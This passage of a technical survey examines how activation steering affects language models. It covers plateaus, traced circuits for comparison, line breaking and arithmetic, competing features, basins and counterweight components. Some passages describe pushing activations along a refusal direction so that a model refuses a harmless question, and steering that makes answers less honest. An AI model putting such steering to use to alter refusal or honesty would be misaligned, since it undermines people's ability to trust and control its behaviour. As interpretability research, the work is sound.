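Nonlinear functions don't necessarily produce plateaus around natural activations. Janiak and colleagues tested trained and untrained models with the same kinds of nonlinear functions, and the untrained models' curves were nearly straight. Training must therefore arrange the many small bends so that they add up between some activations and not between others. Shinkle and Heimersheim found a moderate increase in the number of neurons crossing zero per unit of distance at the boundary, and no such increase for a pair of prompts without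 plateaus.

The objection somewhat weakens the case for error correction as the explanation. Knowing that MLPs produce the plateaus doesn't tell us why training led them to do so. Shinkle and Heimersheim mention earlier work showing that classification networks learn to stretch the space around the boundaries between their classes. A language model also has to choose among alternatives, and MLPs that push different contexts apart could create flat regions even if interference between features weren't a problem.

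### Single directions and their mixtures

The error-correction hypothesis is more specific than stretching in general. It predicts that the network should damp a displacement along a feature less than an equally large displacement in a generic direction, because otherwise it would lose the signal along with the noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by comparing candidate feature directions with mixtures of the same directions.

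They rotated an early activation, usually at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, towards a mixture of two directions at right angles to each other:

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

At φ = 0° the push is purely along d₁, at 90° purely along d₂, and at 45° it is an even mixture. For each φ they found the plateau-breaking angle α, using the median response over 30 short web texts. Their model of the response takes the displacement's component along each feature, raises it to the power p, and adds up the results with a weight for each feature. The plateau should then break where

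(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

α₁ and α₂ are the angles at which the plateau breaks for the two pure directions. The sines appear because turning an activation by α moves it sideways by sin α times its length. If we plot the solutions for all mixtures and scale each axis by the breaking point of its pure direction, they form a superellipse. This curve is a circle at p = 2 and bulges outwards towards a square as p grows.

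At p = 2, the squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem, so after scaling only the overall length of the displacement matters, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as a pure direction. At very large p, each direction has its own independent threshold, and a mixture has no effect until one of its components reaches the threshold alone. If both directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to go further than either of them by a factor of

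sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The last row of the table assumes that each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°.

| p | 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3.4 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra push for an even mixture | 0% | 5% | 6% | 12% | 15% | 41% |
| Plateau-breaking angle of the mixture | 30° | 31.5° | 32° | 34° | 35° | 45° |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted p for several hundred pairs of directions of each kind. The contrastive directions were differences of averages for 33 concepts, including ten natural languages, nine programming languages, gender, wealth and sentiment. They also tested directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. The controls were uniformly random directions, averages of differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most).

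| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

All three kinds of candidate feature have a mean p above 2, and the controls are close to 2. The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held for other layers, for pushes that changed the activation's length, and for several measures of response, with mean p between 2.24 and 2.63. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

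The effect is consistent but small. A typical fitted curve misses the measured points by up to 2%, not far below the 5% or 6% that separates an even mixture from a pure direction. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the result depends on the large number of pairs. The MELBO result is the weakest of the three. Its interval nearly reaches 2, and because the method selects directions for their large effect, we would expect mixtures of them to do somewhat worse anyway.

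The exponent p measures whether the model responds to two directions separately or only to the total displacement. It doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to either direction, because the formula divides each component by that direction's own breaking point. Two directions that need very large pushes can therefore still have a high p.

This distinction matters for superposition. At p = 2, the model's sensitivity has at most as many independent axes as the residual stream has dimensions, and a mixture of two features to which the model is very sensitive affects it more than a single feature to which it is less sensitive. So p must be above 2 for any choice of weights to make 20,000 features in a few thousand dimensions all affect the model more than their mixtures do.

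To check that the method detects error correction where it exists, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied it to a small network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from between 4,096 and 16,384 features. The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 along the network's true features. In one example, the plateau ended at pushes of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.70 along an even mixture and 5.93 along random directions. Along directions that only roughly matched the true features, with a cosine of about 0.8, p was between 2.3 and 2.6. The contrastive directions in language models could therefore also be approximations of the real features, and p may be higher along the real features.

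This check validates the method, but it doesn't show that training leads to error correction. The small network's neurons use the function tanh³, which suppresses small inputs by design, turning 0.1 into 0.001 and 1 into 0.44. The researchers also left the network's connections random, adjusting only their sparsity and two overall scales. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a debate that shows how much can depend on training even in toy models. The debate concerns a network with 50 neurons that learns to compute 100 features. Some researchers argued that under the standard squared-error loss, the network mostly exploits a quirk of the task instead of computing in superposition. In separate work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that it does compute in superposition if the loss uses the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

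Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reason that computation in superposition requires this kind of error correction, so finding the correction is indirect evidence for the computation. Their results would also fit a model that pulls activations back towards a curved surface where natural activations lie, without treating any fixed set of directions as special. They hoped to discover new features by searching for directions with a high exponent p, but early attempts mostly found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. A high p therefore isn't enough to show that a direction is a feature, though it may be necessary.

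### From distance to the answer

Most of these experiments measure how far an activation moves at a late layer, but someone who steers a model usually wants to know when its answer changes. Leaving normalization aside, if the final activation moves by a distance D, the logit difference between two tokens changes by at most D times the length of the difference between their output vectors. So if the distance curve is truly flat over some range of doses, every logit difference is flat there too.

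However, measured plateaus aren't completely flat, and small displacements still have a reduced effect on the final layer. Giglemiani and colleagues found that before the jump, the distance grows in proportion to the push, with a slope that varies from case to case. For pushes from one natural activation towards another, the curve left this straight line at about 12 units on average and was steepest at about 21. The activations are typically about 56 units long.

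Whether this reduced effect can change the answer depends on how close the decision was. Suppose the slight slope of the plateau shifts the log-odds between two tokens by 0.5, and crossing the boundary then shifts them by 10. If the model gave its first answer a probability of 95%, the log-odds were about 3, and the answer flips only at the boundary. At 57%, they were about 0.3, and the answer flips on the plateau. A jump in distance may also leave the answer unchanged, since the activation may move in a direction that affects both tokens equally.

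In practice the two often change together. For the three pairs of dissimilar prompts that Janiak and colleagues examined, the logit difference between the two predicted words followed nearly the same curve as the distance. This is better evidence than a flip in the answer, because the answer would flip even if the logits changed linearly. The exponents for contrastive directions also stayed above 2 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured KL divergence instead of distance. Finlayson and colleagues describe plateaus as basins and found separate ones for refusal and for different languages. They report that the script of the model's top token changed where the activation passed from the English basin to the Chinese one.

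Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also showed that rotations of 20° to 30° change what Gemma writes. Depending on the direction, Gemma continued a neutral sentence about meeting someone by describing a person too poor to buy food or a woman's earrings. They give only one angle for each example, so the samples show that the directions influence the text, but not whether the text stayed the same at smaller angles.

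Plateaus may also matter less for ordinary steering than these experiments suggest. Nearly all the experiments displace the activation in the first few layers, where many later MLPs can still sharpen the response, while researchers often add steering vectors in the middle of the network. When Janiak and colleagues moved the interpolation in Qwen2-1.5B from the first of its 28 layers to the seventh, the jump was still clear but smoother. If a threshold comes from the MLPs, it should therefore be less sharp when the same push is applied at a later layer.

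The evidence is thinner still for numeric answers. The contrastive directions include age and era only as two-way contrasts, not as scales with many values. The nearest comparison is the pair "mist" and "dust", where the response was almost linear. Like those two words, neighbouring years may be similar enough to lie in one region, so a model uncertain between 1902 and 1903 could switch from one to the other without crossing a boundary.

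## Readers whose thresholds have been traced in the network

A threshold that builds up over dozens of MLPs, like the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, has no single reader. But for a few tasks involving numbers, researchers have found the neurons and attention heads that read the representation. In those cases we can predict the curve's shape from the mechanism, then ask whether someone could have guessed the mechanism from the curve alone.

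### One neuron and one attention head

A ReLU neuron outputs ReLU(w·h + b), where the bias b is usually negative. Steering adds α(w·v) to its input, so the neuron starts to fire at

α = −(w·h + b) / (w·v)

With w·h = 0.5, b = −2 and w·v = 0.5, the neuron outputs zero until α = 3, and then its output grows by 0.5 per unit of α. On a prompt where w·h is 1.5, the output starts to grow at α = 1. The dose at which a neuron switches on therefore depends on the prompt as well as the neuron. The neuron's output has no upper limit, so if the response saturates, something else must be limiting it.

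Most newer models use gated neurons, which take two dot products with the activation, pass one through a smooth version of ReLU, and multiply the result by the other. If a push raises both dot products, the output grows roughly with the square of the dose once the gate is open.

An attention head can also create a threshold, although MLPs produce most of the general plateaus around natural activations. The dose at which one token takes most of the head's attention rises with the number of other tokens. Suppose a push raises one token's score by 2 per unit of α, starting from 0, while all other scores stay at 0. That token gets half of the attention at α = 2.3 in a text of 100 tokens and at α = 3.5 in a text of 1,000. At higher doses the head's output levels off because nearly all of its attention is already on that token.

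Several neurons together can produce almost any shape. Take a pair of ReLU neurons like the one that removes small errors from a single feature:

s_t(x) = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(x − t − 1)

The pair's output rises from 0 to 1 between x = t and x = t + 1. The table shows the sum of four such pairs with different starting points t.

| Starting points | x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
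| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row uses eight neurons with sharp thresholds, but the first row produces a step, the second a straight ramp and the third a staircase. In the ramp, each pair of neurons levels off exactly where the next pair starts, so the bends in between cancel. So a smooth curve is not evidence that the neurons behind it respond smoothly.

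### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced how GPT-2 small compares two numbers. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32, and looked at the probabilities of those digits.

Across 10,000 sentences, the model gave the years after the start year 81.7 percentage points more total probability than the start year and the years before it. It gave the year just after the start year 6 points more than the year just before it. This jump is larger than it sounds, because the model spreads most of the probability over the 15 to 20 years after the start year, or about 5% per year.

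To find the responsible components, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on the same sentences with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. They fed activations from this second run into one component at a time and measured how much the 81.7-point gap shrank. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs then raise the logits of later years. When only this circuit got the real sentences and the rest of the model got the altered ones, the gap was still 72.7 points. When the circuit got the altered sentences and the rest got the real ones, the gap fell to −36.6 points.

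In the MLP that the researchers examined most closely, the ten most important neurons together roughly computed greater-than, with a cutoff that followed the start year. No single neuron in any of these MLPs computes it alone, because a neuron's activation only scales the fixed pattern it adds to the logits. A single neuron therefore can't move the cutoff from 32 to 41 when the start year changes.

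Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* got messier results with a different method, which approximates the MLPs with sparse features. For a sentence with the start year 1711, one influential feature promoted years above about 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the start year. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Such narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than like a comparison. If the model works this way, moving the activation smoothly along a "start year" direction would switch features on and off one after another, and the response could have bumps unrelated to greater-than. However, Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence, which may have favoured features specific to it.

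Knowing the circuit is also not enough to determine which direction to push. The activations entering the MLPs are neatly ordered by start year, but removing the main dimensions of that order hardly changed the model's performance. Removing all the start-year information that a linear probe could find in the heads' output only reduced the gap from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Pushing along the apparent year direction might therefore give a nearly flat curve even while the model is comparing years. A sharp cutoff can also be misleading. When the sentence gave the year something ended and left the start year to be predicted, GPT-2 used the same circuit and still predicted later years.

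### Comparing two numbers in Qwen

Researchers did find directions that control a comparison in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the model for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers lie on a curve, but a single direction at layer 13 carries the size of the first number in a form that the model uses. In one example, the researchers replaced the activation's component along this direction in a prompt with 12 and 61 with the component from a prompt with 99 and 61. The model then treated the first number as the larger, but still wrote it as "12", not "99". The same replacement worked in 94% of 400 cases.

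At layer 14, one attention head copies the first number's size to the position of the second number. At that position, the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so each pair of numbers corresponds to a point on a plane. Six neurons in that layer's MLP respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, for example when they are close together. Six neurons in the next layer combine these local results into a comparison that works over the whole range, and the result appears along one direction as a nearly binary signal. Freezing these twelve neurons clearly weakened the effect of interventions on the plane.

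Hindupur and colleagues also measured a two-dimensional dose-response curve. They set the point on the plane to the average position for each pair of values, drawn from nine values between 15 and 95, and recorded how often the model named the first number. The answer changed roughly where the two values are equal. So if we hold the second number at 55 and push only along the first number's direction, the answer should flip when the push reaches the usual position for 55. If the second number is 75, it should flip later.

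The push needed to make one number look as large as another depends on their ratio, because a number's position along the direction grows roughly with its logarithm. In units where the position equals the natural logarithm, making 20 look as large as 40 takes a push of log 2, or about 0.69. Making 60 look as large as 80 has a lower threshold, about 0.29, even though the numerical gap is the same.

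When two numbers are close, noise should also make the switch from one answer to the other more gradual. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used probes to estimate the sizes of two numbers from several models' activations. Comparing the estimates became unreliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. Probes trained to predict directly which number was larger generally did better, which is consistent with the models computing the comparison as a separate quantity.

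Qwen's answer flips at a point that moves with the second number, but the flip alone isn't enough to infer the comparator neurons. A linear reader that subtracts one size from the other, followed by softmax, would flip at the same place. The log-odds would be more informative, since with a linear reader they would keep growing as the numbers get further apart, while a binary signal should make them level off soon after the flip. The traced directions are also only known to be sufficient for changing the answer. The model may have other ways of reaching it, so a weak response to a push along one direction wouldn't show that the comparison is weak.

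### When a Claude model starts a new line

Text in emails, code and scanned documents often has a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight are left, so the model starts a new line.

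The model first counts the characters in the current line. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the activations lie on a twisting curve that spans about six dimensions. Ten overlapping features cover this curve. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65.

Attention heads then compare the count with the line width, and here the curve has a purpose. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines, a head's score would be proportional to their product. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 with a width of 50 but 4,500 with a width of 100, although only the first line is nearly full. Suppose instead that each character turns the count by 2° around a circle, and that the head gives a score of

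10 · cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The score is then 10 for a width of 50 and −1.7 for a width of 100. The head responds to the difference between the two numbers, and its response peaks when five characters are left. In the real model, the extra dimensions make the peak narrower.

One such head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters, because its response is similar on both sides of its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found a head whose output was similar for 5 and for 17 remaining characters. The model adds the outputs of several heads whose peaks are staggered across different distances, like the neurons in the ramp. Together these heads distinguish all the values, and their sum changes smoothly with the number of characters left.

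Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations separated the two cases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some features fire only when the next word would be too long, so there are thresholds within the network as well as in the final softmax.

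To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues changed the model's character count without changing the text. At three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line, and changing the estimate of the remaining space later in the network also did so. The mechanism implies that "aluminum" should fit up to a count of 40 and "tin" up to 45. But a probe of the count in an early layer was typically off by five characters, so a curve averaged over many texts would probably be a sigmoid several characters wide.

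If the substitute count goes far beyond 50, it no longer lines up with the line width, so the heads' response should fade and the probability of a new line might fall again. In text that follows the line width, no count exceeds it, so training would not have taught the model what to do there. A researcher who saw this inverted U might conclude that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model generally, even though each head would be working as usual.

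These interventions move the activation along the curve. A straight push along the probe's direction would move it off the curve, so we would learn little about the heads from a flat response to such a push.

It is unclear how far the mechanism generalizes. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it breaks lines. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the count's subspace at layer 5 had little effect at first, but errors grew as lines became wider.

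### Circles that wrap around

A comparison eventually settles on one answer however far we push, but addition on a circle should behave differently. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and in later layers turns 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

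The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 14 and 24 are at the same point. The circle with period 100 separates them, but it puts 14 and 15 only 3.6° apart. On the circle with period 2, even and odd numbers are on opposite sides. When the researchers switched off only the two neurons for this circle, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. Sharp steps between neighbouring numbers may therefore depend on the circles with the shortest periods.

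The effect of pushing an activation depends on the path it follows. Suppose the last digit is 3, which is at 108° on the circle with period 10. Rotating the activation in steps of 36° gives 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 9, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 again. The table instead shows a push in a straight line towards 0, with its length in multiples of the circle's radius.

| Length of push | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
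|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the circle, as a digit | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Pushing the activation along a straight line makes the answer level off near 0 without wrapping around. The straight path causes this saturation, which a researcher could easily mistake for a lower limit on the answer.

A return to the starting point is also weak evidence by itself, since a full turn in any plane brings the activation back to where it began. The evidence is stronger if the answers in between come in the right order and the circles repeat at different rates. Pushing the sum from 14 to 24 takes the circle with period 10 through a full turn, but the answer should still change because the circles with longer periods are now at different positions. All six circles return to their original positions only at 114.

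Feucht and colleagues saw something similar. They inserted the representation of the sum from the question about August into ordinary addition prompts. This raised the probability of 14, but also that of 114, which occasionally became the more likely answer. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in questions about months because those questions never require them.

They also steered the model by setting each circle to the position of a chosen sum, and the answers shifted to the matching number, month, weekday or hour. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work, calls the explanation incomplete for this reason. At natural size, other information about the sum may outweigh the circles. The experiment shows which answer each position favours, but not how strongly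 the model responds to a displacement of ordinary size.

For months, the effect of a sweep also depends on the layer. At layer 18, sums of 9 and 21 are still distinct, although both lead to September, so sweeping the sum from 1 to 36 should ideally run through the year three times. By layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered the same model, the activations vary with the month rather than the sum, and one turn around the circle covers the year once.

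### Carrying a digit

Addition also involves thresholds, because a column carries into the next only when its total is large enough. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models first represent the carry as a continuous quantity. If the two columns to the right of the current digit add up to 14 and 11, this quantity is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the model rounds it down to a carry of 1. Noise matters only when the quantity is near a whole number. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a quantity of 0.98 wrongly produces a carry 34% of the time, while one of 0.80 almost never does.

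This account comes mainly from probes and from the pattern of the models' errors, so the evidence is weaker than for a traced circuit. But it makes a clear prediction about steering. If the correct sum is 79 and steering gradually raises the total in the units column from 9 to 10, the last digit should change from 9 to 0 and the first from 7 to 8. If the digits don't change at the same dose, the model will answer 70 or 89 at doses between the two changes. A spike in the curve near a multiple of ten could therefore come from the way a model writes digits, even if its estimate of the quantity changes smoothly.

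## Competition between features

When Qwen compares two numbers, the second number determines how far the representation of the first must shift before the answer flips. Other flips may work the same way. If some features in an activation favour one output and others favour another, steering along one feature changes the answer only when that feature outweighs the competing ones. The threshold then depends on the strength of the competing features, and the components that read the steered feature may have no threshold themselves.

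### Rivals that add and rivals that suppress

Suppose a model can either comply with a request or refuse it. A push of size α favours refusal, and a rival feature of strength r favours compliance. If the two add independently to the logits, we might have

log-odds of refusing = 2α − 2r

The answer flips at α = r. A stronger rival moves the threshold, but each unit of α still adds 2 to the log-odds.

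The rival might also suppress the pushed feature, for instance through a gated neuron whose gate closes as the rival grows. Each unit of the push then counts for less when the rival is strong:

log-odds of refusing = 4α / (1 + r) − 2r

Or the push might suppress the rival, until nothing of the rival is left:

log-odds of refusing = 2α − 2 · max(0, r − α)

The table shows the log-odds in each case for a rival of strength 3.

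| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rival suppresses the push | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Push suppresses the rival | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Without steering, the three cases are identical. The answers flip at doses of 3, 6 and 1.5, but a researcher can't identify the mechanism from the flip dose alone, since an additive rival of strength 6 would also flip the answer at 6. The slope is more informative. With a rival of strength 1, the first two formulas give the same results, with a slope of 2. When the rival's strength rises to 3, the additive slope stays at 2 and the suppressed slope falls to 1. A researcher therefore needs to measure the log-odds at several doses, with both a weak and a strong rival.

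Normalization can look like suppression, because a strong rival also lengthens the activation, which shrinks the push's contribution. But the final normalization can't change which answer scores highest, so with an additive rival the flip dose still grows in proportion to r. When the rival suppresses the push, the flip dose grows faster, reaching 1, 3 and 6 as r goes through 1, 2 and 3.

The experiments by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues are consistent with the additive case, since a single steering slope fit the results for every number of examples in the prompt. Pinto's comparisons of chat with tool use are less clear, because in some of them the steepness changed along with the threshold, which could indicate suppression.

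### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues describe a flip as a move from one basin to another. To find basins, they send a circle of activations through a block of layers and measure how far the output moves per degree of rotation. The layers pack neighbouring activations together where this speed is low and stretch them apart where it is high. In some experiments, they remove all the surrounding text except the start marker, so that attention has little to contribute.

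Along a circle through two activations from randomly chosen places in ordinary text, the speed was low near each activation and rose to a peak, called a barrier, between them. Pairs of artificial activations generally lay in one shared basin, with no barrier. Some of these artificial activations were made by shuffling each entry's values among the natural activations, and others were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones.

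On 128 new pairs, barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUC between 0.938 (Qwen 3 8B) and 0.996 (OLMo 3 7B). The artificial activations tended to become shorter at many layers, while natural ones became moderately longer. After further layers, the artificial ones began to lengthen at nearly the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the network gradually moving them back to where natural activations lie.

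Finlayson and colleagues also found basins along steering directions. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. The activations of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" lay in one basin, and many of them had a second, shallower basin further along the refusal direction. When the model refused a harmful request, the arrangement was reversed. The researchers then asked about the sky again, but pushed the first token of the reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin without being pushed.

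Researchers found three basins in Llama for text in English, Chinese and Greek, one for each language. The English basin was by far the largest. A long barrier separated it from the other two, which shared the remaining space. The researchers suggest that the model organizes languages in a hierarchy with English at the top, since most of its training text was in English.

If steering works by moving activations into another basin, a fixed dose will stop short of the barrier on some tokens and overshoot the basin on others. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a separate dose for each token, so that the activation landed where the speed was lowest in the neighbouring basin. They tested this by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia and 10,000 tokens of other web text. The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese.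 (Punctuation and similar tokens make up the rest.)

| Dose | Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web | Not Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best dose for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's main result, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, is for web text, where their share fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. On Wikipedia, the reduction was only about 6%. Tuning a single fixed dose produced most of the improvement. The method in the last row, which tries many doses on each token and compares the results, is still clearly better. The basins therefore give a useful but rough guide to a good dose.

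### Are basins a sign of competition?

A single feature can produce two basins with a barrier between them, so this pattern doesn't establish that two features are competing. The pair of ReLUs that removes small errors from a feature gives two regions where the response changes slowly, separated by one where it changes quickly.

Barriers separated randomly chosen activations, which would rarely represent rival answers to the same question. One might come from a recipe and the other from a court ruling. These barriers also suggest something more general than competition. We would expect them if the layers pull each activation towards its own region, as the activation plateaus around natural activations already suggested.

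Competition is more plausible for refusal and for languages, because in those cases the two basins lead to different outputs for the same prompt. But the larger English basin has two possible explanations. English features may be stronger than competing features, or MLPs trained mostly on English text may have learned to treat a larger region as English. The benefit of choosing the dose for each token doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because knowing where a boundary is helps regardless of what produced it.

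One could test for competition between refusal and compliance by strengthening a compliance feature orthogonal to the refusal feature. If refusal has its own threshold, as in the error-correction theory, the barrier shouldn't move. If the two features compete, the barrier should move further away. Finlayson and colleagues, who call their work largely exploratory, mapped the barriers without varying a competing feature.

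### Later components that push back

A response can also look flat because later components undo part of the push. Researchers first noticed this when they removed parts of a model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer and found that another layer compensated for the loss. They also found that late MLP layers reduce the logit of the top-ranked token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, called self-repair, for individual attention heads on a broad sample of training text. It occurred in several models but was incomplete and noisy.

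Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that certain later components oppose an earlier component all the time, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which they argue looks like a repair even though no backup has switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They paired every statement with a counterpart of the opposite truth value and set these core neurons to different points on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their usual values, at 0 they are halfway between the values for the two statements, and at −1 they have the values for the counterpart. Deleting a neuron also puts it somewhere on this scale,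 but at a different point for each prompt.

At each point, they measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. To do so, they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the counterpart and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead in logits fell. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" means the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. In Gemma, for example, one neuron went from opposing the correct verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. The other 16 components reinforced the core neurons. The proportions may be different among other components, since the researchers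 selected ones that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

A line fitted to three doses predicted the response at two doses between them with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence that the component does not stay inactive until the signal is lost. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1.

An opposing feature can make a steering curve look as if it has plateaued. Suppose steering directly adds 1 to the log-odds per unit of dose, and an opposing feature cancels 0.8 of that until it reaches its limit at dose 2. The log-odds then rise by only 0.2 per unit up to dose 2, and by 1 per unit after that.

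| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Counterweight | 0 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Total | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The total hardly changes up to dose 2 and then rises five times as fast. This threshold appears because one component stopped growing, although it looks as if a component had switched on. We don't yet know whether ordinary steering produces such thresholds, because Ahmad and colleagues observed the levelling off when they reversed a signal past its natural range, whereas steering often amplifies a signal.

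Later components that counteract steering also reduce the slope in log-odds, so a researcher could mistake their effect for suppression by a competing feature. However, they reduce the slope whether or not a competing feature is active. Holding these components at their unsteered values during the sweep would remove their counteracting effect and show the direct effect of steering.

In the models with two core neurons, changing both at a low dose moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. When the researchers changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal.

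### Parts of a steering vector that work against it

The opposition can also come from the steering vector itself. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which small changes to the vector have large and erratic effects. As a loss, they used −log p of a token that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They estimated the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the steering vector. The sharp directions are the 15 with the greatest curvature. They account for only 1% to 5% of the squared length of an ordinary difference-of-averages vector (10% to 22% of its length).

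Azizi and colleagues isolated this part of the vector, rescaled it and used it to steer three models towards four behaviours at three layers each. They report that it reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, on 53% to 100% of inputs.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because an input counts as reversed whenever the token for the opposite behaviour is more probable than the target token under steering, whatever the probabilities were before. Suppose steering raises the target's probability from 10% to 20% and lowers its opposite's from 30% to 25%. The input counts as reversed even though steering made the target more likely. Random directions gave rates between 60% and 86% in most conditions. The rates near 100% for refusal in Llama are above that range, but a rate of 53% is below it and isn't evidence of a reversal.

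The results for longer texts are more convincing. Removing the sharp part from the steering vector improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. In one layer of Mistral, it raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a larger test with 200 prompts per condition, steering with the sharp part alone made answers less honest in all ten conditions, even though the vector was meant to make the models correct misconceptions.

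A vector with such a part can produce an inverted U even if no component that reads the activation reverses its response. For example, if the useful part raises the target token's log-probability by 2α and the sharp part lowers it by 0.5α², the total effect peaks at α = 2 and returns to zero at α = 4.

A direction can have high curvature even if no features suppress each other. If every logit is linear in the dose, the second derivative of −log p is the probability-weighted variance of the tokens' slopes. Curvature can therefore be high because the direction moves the logits of several probable tokens by very different amounts, so that those tokens compete through softmax.

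### Hysteresis

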